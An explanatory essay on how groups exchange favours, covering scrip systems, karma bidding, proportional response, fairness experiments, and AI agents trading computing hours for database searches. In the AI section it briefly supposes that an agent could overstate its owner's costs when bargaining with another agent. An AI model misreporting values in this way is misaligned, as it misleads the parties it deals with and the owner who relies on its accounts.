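Families on Capitol Hill in Washington, D.C., founded a babysitting co-operative in the late 1950s, and it had more than 200 members by the early 1970s. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977), written by two former members, used it as a model of a whole economy. The co-op ran on scrip, a currency valid only within a group. Each new family received 20 hours' worth of scrip, in coupons each good for half an hour of babysitting, and had to return the same amount when it left. Families also paid 14 hours a year towards administration.

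Most families wanted some scrip in reserve before they went out. But a family could earn scrip only when another family went out, so the more they all tried to save, the fewer chances they had to earn. The administrators made the shortage worse by collecting more scrip than they spent. With 200 families, the co-op would have issued 4,000 hours of scrip and collected 2,800 a year in dues. If the administrators had left a quarter of the dues unspent, 700 hours a year would have left circulation.

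According to *The Capitol Hill Babysitting Coop* (Cavanaugh, 2008), the co-op tried requiring couples to go out at least once every six months, but the rule did not work. The co-op then gave new families 30 hours of scrip and still asked for only 20 back. Couples felt able to spend, which made it easier for others to earn. But every new family added ten hours that nobody had to return. Within a few years, most families had plenty of scrip and few wanted to babysit.

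### How many chips a group needs

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) explains both crises with one model. In each round, one member needs a favour and must have a chip to pay for it. Each member who can provide the favour chooses whether to volunteer, and the system picks one volunteer at random.

As in exchanges between two people, each extra chip is worth less than the last, so a sensible member volunteers only when she has fewer chips than some threshold. She should earn another chip only if the favour it will eventually buy, discounted for the wait, is worth at least what helping costs her now. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) shows that in a large group of patient people, a strategy of this kind is close to optimal if the others use one too.

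For example, suppose everyone in a large group has Ana's benefit-cost ratio of 2 and needs help about once a week. They value help about 2 per cent less for each week they have to wait, and there is always someone able to help. Solving the model gives these results:

| Average chips per member | Members stop volunteering at | Requests met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 chips | 50% |
| 2 | 14 chips | 67% |
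| 3 | 12 chips | 77% |
| 4 | 10 chips | 86% |
| 4.5 | 8 chips | 92% |
| 4.6 | 0 chips | None |

Adding chips helps at first because fewer people run out. But it also makes chips easier to earn, so people feel less need to save and stop volunteering sooner. Just above an average of 4.56 chips per member, members together want to hold fewer chips than exist, whatever threshold the others use. Chips then become worthless, so nobody volunteers to earn them.

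Kash and colleagues prove that every such system has a critical amount like this. The best supply is just below it, but exceeding it even slightly ends all exchange. In this example, a cautious organiser would choose four chips each and give up 6 per cent of requests for a margin of safety.

Raising the price of a favour from one chip to two has the same effect as halving the supply of chips, and is often easier. As a group grows, the organiser can lower the price and let newcomers join with no chips. If prices adjust freely, a glut of chips should raise prices rather than cause a crash. But members would then have to haggle, and might hold back chips to speculate. Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt (2007), in *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co‐op*, also prove that a market with fixed prices has an optimum quantity of money.

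Members who help without payment have a similar effect to extra chips. They benefit everyone else up to a point, but with enough of them, nobody else has a reason to work. In one example from Kash and colleagues, each member can meet 1 per cent of requests and makes one request a day. About 1,145 people who always help are enough to stop everyone else from volunteering, however large the group. Hoarders have the opposite effect, because the chips they collect drop out of circulation.

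### Members who can rarely help

In a group too, one-for-one chips mean that over a long period each member receives about as many favours as they give. Suppose Ben, with his benefit-cost ratio of 6, joins the group of people like Ana when there are four chips per member. He keeps volunteering until he has 20 chips, while the others stop at ten. His greater willingness to work raises the share of his requests that are met only from 86 to 89 per cent.

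How often a member can earn matters much more. Kash and colleagues give a formula for the share of requests that a member can pay for. Let r be her chances of earning a chip for each request she makes, and k her threshold. If r is 1, the share is k/(k + 1). Otherwise, it is

(r − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r^(k+1)).

With a threshold of ten, someone with one chance to earn for every request she makes can pay for 91 per cent of her requests, but someone with one chance for every two requests can pay for only 50 per cent. A higher threshold wouldn't help the second person, because she rarely has anything to save. A single parent who can't leave home in the evening may be in this position, even if she would gladly do more.

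The organiser could favour volunteers who have few chips. Kash and colleagues think this might help, but warn that it could also cause a crash by giving people less reason to save. Loans or pooling chips with friends would help people who are short of chips for a while, but not people who permanently lack chances to earn. The group has to charge those members less per favour, as with Ana's apples, or give them chips, which is partly a gift.

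### False identities

On a website, a member can also get more work by volunteering under several names. If Carol gets one chance to earn for every two requests she makes, one false identity doubles her chances and raises the share of requests she can pay for from 50 to 91 per cent. A second raises it to 99 per cent, and a third adds almost nothing. A modest cost for opening an account may therefore deter most people from opening extra ones.

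But some of Carol's extra chances would otherwise have gone to other members, who then have more reason to copy her. False identities also make a crash more likely. In one of Kash and colleagues' examples, the system normally works with up to about 10.25 chips per member. If a fifth of the members create one false identity each, it crashes at 9.5.

People can gain even more from false identities if newcomers receive free chips. Under the co-op's revised rule, someone who could join under a new name, spend ten hours of scrip and leave would get ten hours of babysitting for nothing each time. Parents who know each other would notice, but this might go unnoticed on a website.

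### Bidding with karma

With scrip, every favour usually has the same price, whereas karma systems let people bid more when their need is urgent. Karma systems apply to resources that people repeatedly compete for, such as a ride at rush hour or the right to go first at a junction. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes the basic rule, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, and the system shares the payment among the members.

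Suppose Ana, Ben, Carol and Dan share a van and have 12 points of karma each. One round might go as follows:

1. Ana has a hospital appointment and bids 8. Ben bids 3, Carol bids 2 and Dan bids nothing.
2. Ana gets the van and pays 8 points, which leaves her with 4.
3. The system divides the 8 points equally, so each person receives 2. Ana now has 6 and the others have 14.

The total is still 48 points, so the system can run indefinitely without issuing more. The others can now outbid Ana more easily, and she has to let them use the van for a while if she wants to save up again.

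Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, argue that karma is fairer than money here because people can earn it only by giving way to others. Under surge pricing, a rich passenger can always outbid a poor one. They find that when people are alike and think ahead, bidding can give the resource to those who need it most while treating people fairly over time. Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, found that self-interested bidders came very close to the total welfare a central planner could achieve. Elokda and colleagues know of only one similar system in real use, in which American food banks bid for donations with an artificial currency.

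Karma works well for people whose urgency varies, but less well for people who are always in a hurry. If the system shares payments equally, everyone has the same amount to spend over a long period. Suppose Ana urgently needs the van one day in ten and Ben five days in ten. Ben has to spread the same amount over five times as many urgent days, so Ana can usually outbid him when both are in a hurry, even if his need is greater.

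Like the bargaining rules that ignore units, karma can't respond to need. If everything at stake became ten times as important to Ben, he would bid as before. Elokda and colleagues propose correcting for some differences between members by changing how the system redistributes karma.

### Lending computing power

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) uses credits without bidding to share memory in computing clusters. Operators often use max-min fairness instead, which raises the smallest allocation as far as possible without giving anyone more than they ask for. They apply it afresh each round, so someone who lent memory earlier gets no priority later.

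The Karma system guarantees each user a fixed part of their share. Users who don't need a unit earn a credit when someone else borrows it, and users spend a credit for each unit they borrow. They also receive free credits each round for the part of their share that isn't guaranteed. When there isn't enough for everyone, the users with the most credits get priority.

In their example, three users share six units a round and each needs two units a round on average. If we call them Ana, Ben and Carol, they receive:

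| Round | Max-min fairness (Ana, Ben, Carol) | Karma (Ana, Ben, Carol) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total | 10, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 8 |

Carol uses little in the first three rounds, so by the fourth she has 11 credits to Ana's 6 and Ben's 7.

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma with real demand patterns from 100 users over 900 rounds. The best-off user received four times as much memory as the worst-off under max-min fairness, but 1.5 times as much under Karma. Both systems used about 95 per cent of the memory, so Karma was fairer with almost no loss in total use.

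Equal totals don't guarantee that everyone gains by taking part. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, simulated 50 users over 500 rounds and gave each a share equal to their average demand. Karma left about 36 per cent of users worse off than if they had kept their own share and never lent or borrowed, though the losses were small, about 4 per cent for the worst-off user. Their own system, LendRecoup, which gives users who have lent units priority in getting them back, left nobody worse off. But Karma left a smaller gap between users. The worst-off user received 39 per cent as much as the best-off, adjusted for the size of their shares, compared with 26 per cent under LendRecoup.

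Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no system that repays lenders in this way, wastes nothing and treats users alike can always make honesty the best policy. In their proof, a user who pretends to need nothing in the first round builds up a claim on later rounds, and her total rises from 4 units to 4.5. Vuppalapati and colleagues show that under a version of Karma with no guaranteed share, such a lie can raise a user's total by at most half. The lie works only if she can predict everyone's future demand, and if she guesses wrong, she can lose far more than she stood to gain.

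### Proportional response

Groups can also find a rate of exchange without chips. Under proportional response, each member divides what they can give among their partners in proportion to what each last gave them. Fang Wu and Li Zhang studied this rule in *Proportional Response Dynamics Leads to Market Equilibrium* (2007) as a model of file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, where users send data to those who send them data.

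Suppose Ana has ten hours a week to give, Ben has eight and Carol has six, and an hour of anyone's help is equally useful. In the first week, each divides their time equally between the other two. Ana receives four hours from Ben and three from Carol, so the next week she gives Ben four sevenths of her time and Carol three sevenths. Ben and Carol also divide their time in proportion to the hours they received.

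| Week | Ana gives (Ben, Carol) | Ben gives (Ana, Carol) | Carol gives (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| After one round | 5.7, 4.3 | 5, 3 | 3.3, 2.7 |
| After two rounds | 6.0, 4.0 | 5.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |
| In the long run | 6, 4 | 6, 2 | 4, 2 |

In the long run, each person receives as many hours as they give. Wu and Zhang proved that the process converges to a market equilibrium, the outcome if each person's hours had a price and everyone spent their earnings on the best value available. In this equilibrium, everyone's hours have the same price.

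The exchange rate changes if one person's time is scarce. If Ben and Carol could help Ana but not each other, both would give her all their time, and she would receive 14 hours for her ten. If she had 20 hours to give and all three could help each other, Ben and Carol would still give her all their time, but she would receive only 14 hours for her 20. The rate depends on supply and on who can help whom, and no one has to judge whether it is fair.

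If some people's help is more useful, members respond in proportion to the value they received from each person instead of the number of hours. Only the proportions matter, so nobody has to compare their benefits with anyone else's. But the rule assumes the hours on offer are fixed, which suits spare bandwidth better than babysitting, where Ana could offer less. It also fails for the ring in which Ana can help only Ben, Ben only Carol, and Carol only Ana. Ana receives nothing from Ben, so under the rule she has no reason to help him.

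### Partners who can replace each other

Without tokens, many people rely on a few regular partners. *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) studies networks in which several people can do the same favour and each pair enforces its own exchange. In these networks, an extra partner matters only when none of the others can help.

Suppose everyone makes requests equally often, each partner is free half the time, and everyone in Ana's network has the same costs, benefits and number of partners as she does. Two partners meet 75 per cent of her requests. A third would add 12.5 per cent, worth 0.5 to her per request. In return, she would have to answer about 29 per cent of his requests, at a cost of 0.58, so she is better off without him however patient she is.

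In a network of people like Ben, the same calculation allows each person four partners, who together meet 94 per cent of requests. Çelebi proves that the number of partners has such a limit, and reports that in 72 Indian villages, more than 95 per cent of people had fewer than five favour-exchange relationships. If only one person could do each kind of favour, people in the model would cooperate either with everyone or with no one.

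Differences between people also tend to separate them. Someone with four partners sends each about 23 per cent of their requests, while Ana, with two, sends each 37.5 per cent, so people like Ben prefer each other as partners. They gain more from each favour relative to its cost, and they also get help more often, so the network adds to the inequality. Çelebi's model fits what happened in the former Soviet Union after market reforms, when poor people's favour networks shrank, rich people's grew, and ties between the two groups broke.

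### A limit on what members must do

A community can also punish refusals together. *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which the cost of a favour varies and everyone must help when it is below a set limit. The community excludes anyone who breaks this rule, and anyone who refuses to help exclude a rule-breaker. Masson and colleagues prove that there is always some limit at which the system is stable and benefits everyone who takes part. But the system may not be stable at the limit that creates the most value.

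For example, suppose a lift is worth €6 and its cost is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10. The total gain is largest if people help whenever the cost is below €6. Each member then gains an average of €1.80 for each pair of requests, one made and one received. Someone facing a cost of almost €6 will help only if she expects to make at least 3.3 more requests herself. If members expect to make only 2.5, the highest cost limit they will keep to is €4.

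If everyone must do any favour that costs them no more than a common limit, people whose costs are usually lower must grant a larger share of requests. If Ana's costs are spread evenly from zero to €20 and Ben's from zero to €10, a limit of €4 requires her to grant a fifth of requests and him two fifths. If they make requests equally often, he does two favours for each of hers. That may seem fair, since helping is usually harder for her, but the rule works only if the others can tell what the favours she refuses would have cost her.

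## What people do when their costs and benefits differ

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on people helping when a favour costs them little, although nobody else can see the cost. Degan and colleagues tested whether people do this when money is at stake. Their 194 participants, mostly undergraduates, each played about 12 games in a Canadian laboratory, with a randomly chosen partner for each game.

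In each round of a game, both people decided at the same time whether to do the other a favour worth 10 points. The favour cost the giver either 1 point or a higher amount, which was 11 in half of the sessions and 15 in the rest. Only the giver knew which cost applied. In 90 per cent of rounds exactly one of the two had the low cost, and in the others neither did. Each round had an 85 per cent chance of leading to another.

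People did the favour 54 per cent of the time when the cost was low and 11 per cent of the time when it was high. Degan and colleagues score efficiency from 0, for pairs who help only when the cost is high, to 100 per cent, for pairs who help only when it is low. The average was 63 per cent, but a pair who never helped each other would still score about 12 per cent when the high cost was 11 and 40 per cent when it was 15. People therefore achieved roughly half of the possible gain over no exchange.

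### Who keeps count

Degan and colleagues then estimated which strategies best explained the last five games of each session. In half the sessions, the screen also showed the balance of favours in large print, though players could work it out from the history.

| Strategy | High cost 15 | High cost 15, balance shown | High cost 11 | High cost 11, balance shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never help | 46% | 44% | 52% | 19% |
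| Help whenever it is cheap | 27% | 24% | 15% | 42% |
| Help when it is cheap, unless already owed one or two favours | 12% | 25% | 29% | 39% |
| Take strict turns | 15% | 8% | 5% | 0% |

The third row is the chip rule with one or two chips each. The fourth is equality matching in the narrow sense, and its share was too small to distinguish from zero. People who kept count therefore seem to have tolerated some imbalance. Showing people the balance raised the chip rule's share by 11 to 12 percentage points. The chip rule's true share may be higher, since someone who would stop helping only when owed five favours looks like someone who isn't counting unless the balance reaches five.

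People didn't always follow their incentives. Helping whenever the cost is low isn't stable when only the giver can see the cost, yet this strategy explained 15 to 42 per cent of play. When the high cost was 11, people could also have earned more by requiring anyone who had reached the limit of their debt to help even at that cost. This would have lost the pair 1 point each time, whereas excusing a creditor from a low-cost favour loses them 9. The stricter rule was stable and would have earned each person about 4 points a round instead of 3.5, but there was no clear sign that anyone used it. Degan and colleagues suggest that people may find it more acceptable to reward someone who has given a lot than to demand a favour at very high cost from someone who owes one.

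Everyone in this experiment faced the same benefits and the same odds of a high cost. One for one was therefore also the rate that gave equal costs, equal gains and equal returns on cost, so we can't tell from the results which of these the participants cared about.

### Matching a partner's effort

Székely and colleagues studied what people do when they can see how hard a partner is working. Across four experiments, 142 people watched a partner press a button repeatedly to reach a hidden target, then took a turn themselves. Reaching the target earned 1 or 5 points, and every point improved the pair's chance of a bonus they would share equally. The partner was really a computer program, which was given the reward in advance and pressed more when it was 5 points.

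In one condition, participants knew that their own reward would be small when their partner's was large, and large when their partner's was small. If the partner worked hard, they could put in less effort, because only 1 point was at stake for them. Copying the partner was bad for both, because it meant working hard for the small reward and risking the large one.

In the first experiment, participants in this condition averaged 232 button presses after a hard-working partner and 229 after one who did little. But these averages combined two groups. Some people sensibly worked harder when their partner had worked less, while others matched their partner's effort, leaving both worse off.

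The third experiment tested whether the matchers just wanted to look competent. Its 20 participants were told that their partner believed the two rewards were always opposite, so anyone who wanted to look competent to that partner would do the reverse of what the partner did. Participants still pressed more after a hard-working partner, 308 times against 260.

In the fourth experiment, people who matched a human partner's effort stopped doing so when they thought the partner was a computer. Székely and colleagues conclude that people match effort because they prefer fairness, which ultimately helps them attract and keep good partners. But the computer test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers grouped people by how they had behaved with the human partner. Any part of that behaviour due to chance would tend to disappear with a second partner. The difference also shrank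 in the other group, though it didn't vanish.

Participants then read about one person who chose equal effort and gains, and another who chose what was best for the team. Both groups thought the second person had made the right choice and said they would do the same. So the matchers had made sacrifices for a kind of equality they didn't endorse when asked.

Matching effort resembles the equal-cost rule, but both partners were pressing the same kind of button, so equal cost and equal numbers were hard to tell apart. *It's the cost that counts!* (Katz and Tomasello, 2026) separates them better, in three experiments with 192 children aged 4 to 7. When two people gave away identical things, the 6- and 7-year-olds preferred to reward the one who had valued theirs more. The 4- and 5-year-olds had no such preference. Children therefore seem to care what a gift cost the giver by about age six, though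 their choice of whom to reward doesn't show how much extra they think the costlier gift deserves.

### What people call fair and what they ask for

Under the equity principle, people should receive in proportion to what they contribute. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams developed this idea in the 1960s to explain how workers judge their pay. He proposed that they compare their ratio of rewards to contributions with other people's. If Ana and Ben count benefits as rewards and costs as contributions, the principle gives equal return on cost, a rate of 1.73. If they count only the number of favours, it gives one for one. They therefore have to agree on what to count before the principle is much use.

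The economist James Konow proposed a narrower version, the accountability principle, under which a person's share should depend only on things they can control. Ana would deserve more for spending longer on a repair, but not for being born with steady hands.

In *Money or morality*, Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019) compared what people say about such cases with how they bargain. At a laboratory in Bochum, Germany, 72 students earned money from a quiz similar to an IQ test (representing talent), from counting ones in rows of digits (effort), and from a coin toss (luck). Each student then bargained with five partners in turn. Each pair pooled their earnings and had five minutes to agree on how to divide them. If they failed to agree, both got nothing for that round.

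Before learning about any of this, the students had said how two other people should divide such earnings. Luhan and colleagues sorted the students' answers into four views and asked them again after the bargaining. To see how the views differ, suppose Ana earned €12 from effort, €8 from talent and €3 from luck, while Ben earned €8 from effort, €5 from talent and nothing from luck.

| View | Each person keeps their earnings from | Ana gets | Ben gets | Held before | Held after |
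|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Nothing | €18 | €18 | 0% | 10% |
| Choice egalitarian | Effort | €20 | €16 | 26% | 11% |
| Meritocratic | Effort and talent | €21.50 | €14.50 | 44% | 35% |
| Libertarian | All three | €23 | €13 | 29% | 44% |

They split the rest equally in each case. The accountability principle fits the choice egalitarian view best, because people control their effort more than their talent or luck.

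These views had little effect on the bargaining. Almost 70 per cent of first offers from people who had earned more than their partner were closest to the libertarian division, which suited them best. More than half of first offers from those who had earned less were closest to an equal split, although no student had favoured equal splits beforehand. When a higher earner's stated view conflicted with the most profitable of the four, the first offer followed the stated view only 3 per cent of the time. Lower earners were less opportunistic. In the same situation, they followed their stated view 33 per cent of the time and made the most profitable offer 7 per cent of the time. Most of their other offers fell in between.

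Luhan and colleagues found that the Nash solution described the final agreements well when they used people's claims in place of their fallbacks. On average, higher earners claimed everything they had earned, while lower earners claimed about three quarters of their own earnings plus a quarter of their partner's. With these shares, Ana would claim €23 and Ben €15.50. Ana would then get €21.75, which is half of the €36 plus half of the difference between the two claims.

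This formula accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in accepted offers. But the researchers estimated the typical claims from offers in the same experiment, and people get more when there is more to divide, so the close fit doesn't show that the formula would predict how other people bargain. The experiment also concerned money that people had already earned, and nobody measured how much each student minded the counting, which is the kind of difference that matters between Ana and Ben.

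### When one person has more to give

People can also differ in how much they have to give and how much good their giving does. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied both differences together. They recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished the experiment. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and in each round both people received tokens and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Each person's contribution was multiplied by their productivity, and the pair split the total equally.

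Contributing to this fund is like doing a favour. If Ana's productivity is 1.9, each token she contributes returns 0.95 to her and gives Ben 0.95, so it costs her only 0.05. If Ben's productivity is 1.3, each token he contributes costs him 0.35 and gives Ana 0.65.

For each of the five versions, the table shows what each person gains per round if both contribute everything, and the lowest continuation probability at which full contribution can last, according to Hauser and colleagues' formula.

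| Version | Tokens (Ana, Ben) | Productivity (Ana, Ben) | Gain (Ana, Ben) | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 30, 30 | 0.25 |
| Unequal tokens | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 5, 55 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 30, 30 | 0.37 |
| More tokens for the more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 12.5, 62.5 | 0.23 |
| More tokens for the less productive | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 47.5, −2.5 | None |

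The results mostly followed this pattern. Pairs created the most value when the more productive person had more tokens, and contributed far less when the less productive person had more. Unequal tokens also reduced contributions when both people were equally productive. Unequal productivity alone caused no clear difference between the shares the two people contributed.

When the more productive person had more tokens, they usually contributed the same fraction of their tokens as the other person. When the less productive person had more, they often gave only as many tokens as the other person. In 12 per cent of rounds in this second version, the poorer person gave all 25 of their tokens and the richer person gave 25 of their 75.

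In both of these versions, Ana and Ben each gain 15 tokens if they each contribute 25. If Ana has the 75 tokens and contributes the other 50 as well, she loses 2.5 and Ben gains 47.5. If Ben has the 75 tokens and does the same, he loses 17.5 and Ana gains 32.5. People were therefore more willing to give up equal gains when they lost little by it and their partner gained a lot. They may have cared about the total, but they may also have wanted to finish with equal amounts, since Ana and Ben both end the round with 87.5 tokens if they contribute everything in the fourth version.

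Hauser and colleagues also calculate which division of tokens sustains full contributions at the lowest continuation probability. For these productivities, that division gives Ana about 69 tokens and Ben 31. If both contribute everything, they get an equal return on cost, as they did with partial favours. However, the researchers assigned the tokens in the experiment, so the success of the fourth version doesn't show that people would choose such a division themselves.

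### Favours between people of different rank

The adults in these experiments mostly dealt with strangers, but people who know each other may not expect a favour back. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) reports six online studies with 599 adults in the United States. In the first four, participants read about everyday favours, such as buying someone a coffee, and predicted who would do the favour next time.

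In the first study, participants rated how likely each possibility was from 1 to 7. If the two people were equals, participants thought it slightly more likely that the other person would take a turn (4.75) than that the same person would do the favour again (4.49). If one had more power or status, they thought the same person was much more likely to do it again (5.25 against 3.48). With no information about the relationship, they thought both were about equally likely. A second study found that it made no difference whether the higher- or lower-ranked person had done the first favour.

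Some of this comes from customs about particular tasks, such as a junior colleague walking to a senior one's office for a meeting. In the fourth study, participants guessed who would do the favour, then learned who had done it. For people of different rank, they expected a repeat 70 to 76 per cent of the time when they had guessed correctly and 40 to 45 per cent of the time when they had guessed wrongly. Even the lower rate was about twice the rate for equals.

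In the last two studies, participants chose whether to give or receive in games with simulated partners, and earned points only if the partner chose the other role. In the final study, receiving earned two points and giving earned one. After a successful first round with a partner of different rank, participants kept the same roles about 76 to 84 per cent of the time, even when that meant giving again for the smaller reward. With a partner of equal rank, they did so 53 to 56 per cent of the time. People predicted turn-taking between equals more often than they practised it, perhaps because swapping roles risked both partners choosing the same role and earning nothing.

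In an article from MIT, Saxe suggests that people do the extra work of keeping track of turns when they want to maintain an equal relationship. If so, Ana and Ben would have more use for a careful tally as neighbours than as manager and employee. But the studies covered only the next favour of the same kind. An employee whose manager always buys the coffee may repay her by staying late, and the two might consider that a fair exchange.

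Chen and Saxe also asked other participants how much effort each favour took and how much each person benefited. Differences in effort and benefit had very little effect on who people thought would act next. Katz and Tomasello found that older children care about the giver's cost, but the two studies measured different things, so their findings may not conflict. Ana may feel more grateful for a costly favour without thinking that it changes whose turn it is.

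### Choosing a rate

None of these experiments asked two people with different costs to agree on how many favours each should do for the other. The nearest example is an anecdote that a member of one household posted online. The household records chores and settles up about every ten days, at prices its members negotiate. The price of unloading the dishwasher started at about 1.33 times that of taking out the rubbish and later rose to about twice as much, because the dishwasher needed unloading more often and more promptly.

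The prices seem to follow the burden of each job, as under the equal-cost rule, although everyone gets the same price for a given job, however much they mind doing it. Another reader saw a problem for people with high standards. Someone who wants a spotless floor will either lose the job to a person who charges less and cleans less thoroughly, or have to accept a low price for doing it properly. The household says that the system depends on good faith, and we can't infer from one satisfied household how often such a system would fail.

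The experiments suggest that people follow different rules. The matchers in Székely and colleagues' experiment behaved as if they wanted equal costs. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, many of the richer but less productive people stopped at equal numbers of tokens, which also produced equal gains, while the richer and more productive ones gave more. The bargainers in Luhan and colleagues' experiment tended to choose whichever idea of fairness paid them best.

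The matchers acted more equally than they said they should, while the bargainers acted more selfishly than their stated views implied. One likely reason is that the matchers shared any bonus equally, so they could show fairness only through effort, whereas every euro a bargainer conceded went to someone else.

A better test would assign Ana's and Ben's costs and benefits to two people as amounts of money, rule out side payments, and ask them to agree on a rate. With the present numbers, equal gains and equal return on cost give rates of 1.6 and 1.73, which are too close to tell apart. If a favour were worth 16 to Ben instead of 6, those rates would be 3.6 and 2.83, while equal numbers would still give a rate of 1 and equal cost a rate of 2.

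## Use among AI agents

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small business and leave much of the office work to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks on its own. Ben's agent has a computer that is idle most nights. Ana's agent can search a database of property sales, up to a monthly limit. Each agent could use what the other has, but neither is allowed to spend money, so they trade computing hours for searches.

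The costs and benefits of these favours mostly fall on the owners. When Ana's agent does a search for Ben, it uses up one she may need before the end of the month, and an hour lent on Ben's computer delays any job he adds that night. Each favour also takes up some of the helping agent's time. The benefit of a favour is whatever it adds to the work the other owner asked for. If the values are the same as before, any rate between half an hour and six hours of computing per search leaves both owners better off.

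An agent's own statement of these values is weak evidence. Ben's agent could claim that an hour costs 4 instead of 1 as easily as Ben could, and it may not know the true figure, because Ben never told it which jobs are urgent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a test in which agents traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. It had guessed his taste correctly but misjudged what a second snowboard was worth to him.

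What agents do is better evidence than what they say, but it depends heavily on their instructions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) gave coding agents a limited number of turns per task and counted how often they also did favours for another agent. With 15 turns, they did a favour on 86 per cent of tasks. With eight turns, the rate was 43 per cent, and with four it was zero, as if the agents had no turns to spare. But when agents with four turns were told to help where possible, the rate rose to 87 per cent. A refusal may therefore mean only that nobody asked the agent to be helpful.

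### Inferring another agent's motives

Tit for tat responds only to what the other party did last. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that also estimates why the other party did it. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values other agents' payoffs to the extent that it believes they are Bayesian Reciprocators too:

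value of an action = own payoff + (probability that the other is the same kind) × (other's payoff)

If Ben's agent works this way, it gives up 1 to do a favour that brings Ana 4, so it helps when the probability is above 1/4. Ana's agent gives up 2 to do a favour that brings Ben 6, so it helps when the probability is above 1/3.

Each agent starts with a probability of a half that the other is a reciprocator. It divides the rest among the other kinds of agent, say a quarter for selfish agents and a quarter for altruistic ones, which count everyone's payoff equally. Both agents therefore begin by helping. After each action, they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the kinds that were most likely to act that way. Suppose one action in 40 is a mistake, and Ana's agent refuses its first request. Only a selfish agent would refuse on purpose, so the probability that Ana's agent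 is a reciprocator falls from 50 to about 5 per cent, and Ben's agent stops helping.

Ben's agent interprets the same refusal differently if it had just refused Ana's agent. A reciprocator would then have refused too, while an altruist would have helped, so the probability that Ana's agent is a reciprocator rises to about 66 per cent. The agents can therefore excuse justified refusals, which wasn't possible with the simple records that Clark and colleagues studied. To judge the refusal, Ben's agent has to work out what Ana's agent believes about it, which depends in turn on what Ana's agent thinks Ben's agent believes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each agent calculate what an outsider would conclude from the events that both agents saw.

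The design was tested by simulated evolution, in which successful kinds of agent spread through a population of ten. In the first tests, the costs, benefits and options differed in every interaction. The reciprocator became the most common kind once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, it stayed ahead of selfish agents as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. When pairs met only once but everyone could watch their interactions, it spread through reputation, though selfish agents took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong.

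Tit for tat needs the same two options every time, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared it with the reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each party either helps or doesn't. They also included more forgiving versions of tit for tat and several other fixed rules. Without the reciprocator, agents that never helped won in most settings. When the researchers added the reciprocator, it was the most common kind of agent in nearly all settings, and cooperation survived more mistakes, shorter relationships and lower benefit-cost ratios.

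The reciprocator had a large advantage in these contests because its list of possible opponents included every kind that took part. Ana's agent would have no such list. Like the utilitarian rule, the design requires a common scale. If we divide Ben's numbers by ten, Ana's agent never helps, even if it is certain that Ben's agent is a reciprocator. A reciprocator that is confident its partner is one too keeps no tally of favours, so if nine requests in ten came from Ben, Ana's agent would go on granting them at a loss to her. The reciprocator did beat an agent that tried to keep payoffs balanced, but in that contest both sides needed help equally often.

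### Learning agents with unequal rewards

Another approach is to train agents to avoid unfair outcomes. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and gradually does more of whatever earns it rewards. Earlier researchers reduced an agent's reward whenever it received more or less than the others. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire when the agents aren't alike. In its example, one of two prisoners serves five extra years whatever happens, because of an earlier conviction. If he betrays the other, who stays silent, he serves five years and the other serves three, so someone who compared only the sentences would think the betrayer was the victim.

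Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's rewards before comparing them. They keep a running total in which older rewards gradually fade, and score it as

(current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far).

If we score the prisoners' sentences in the same way, both get 0.67 when both stay silent. Ana's monthly gain ranges from −20 to 40 and Ben's from −10 to 60, so their scores are equal when Ana does 8.4 favours for Ben's ten. This is close to the 7.78 favours in the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, which measures gains relative to no exchange instead of the worst outcome. Neither deal depends on the units.

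The modified method also gives a larger penalty for unfairness to agents whose actions affect others more. It limits each agent's comparisons to the agents it can see and whatever information they pass on about the rest.

The rescaled penalty for inequality was tested in two simulated worlds. In one of them, Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. One agent earns 1.5 per coin and the other 0.5. Agents that learned only from their own rewards took every coin they could and averaged a reward of about zero. With the penalty, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

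In Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back only if enough remain nearby, and agents can temporarily knock each other out of the game. Half of them earn three times as much per apple as the others. One of the older penalties punished the low earners so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. Under another, they singled out the high earners for attack because that narrowed the gap. With the changes, low earners no longer singled out high earners, and both groups kept picking apples without exhausting them.

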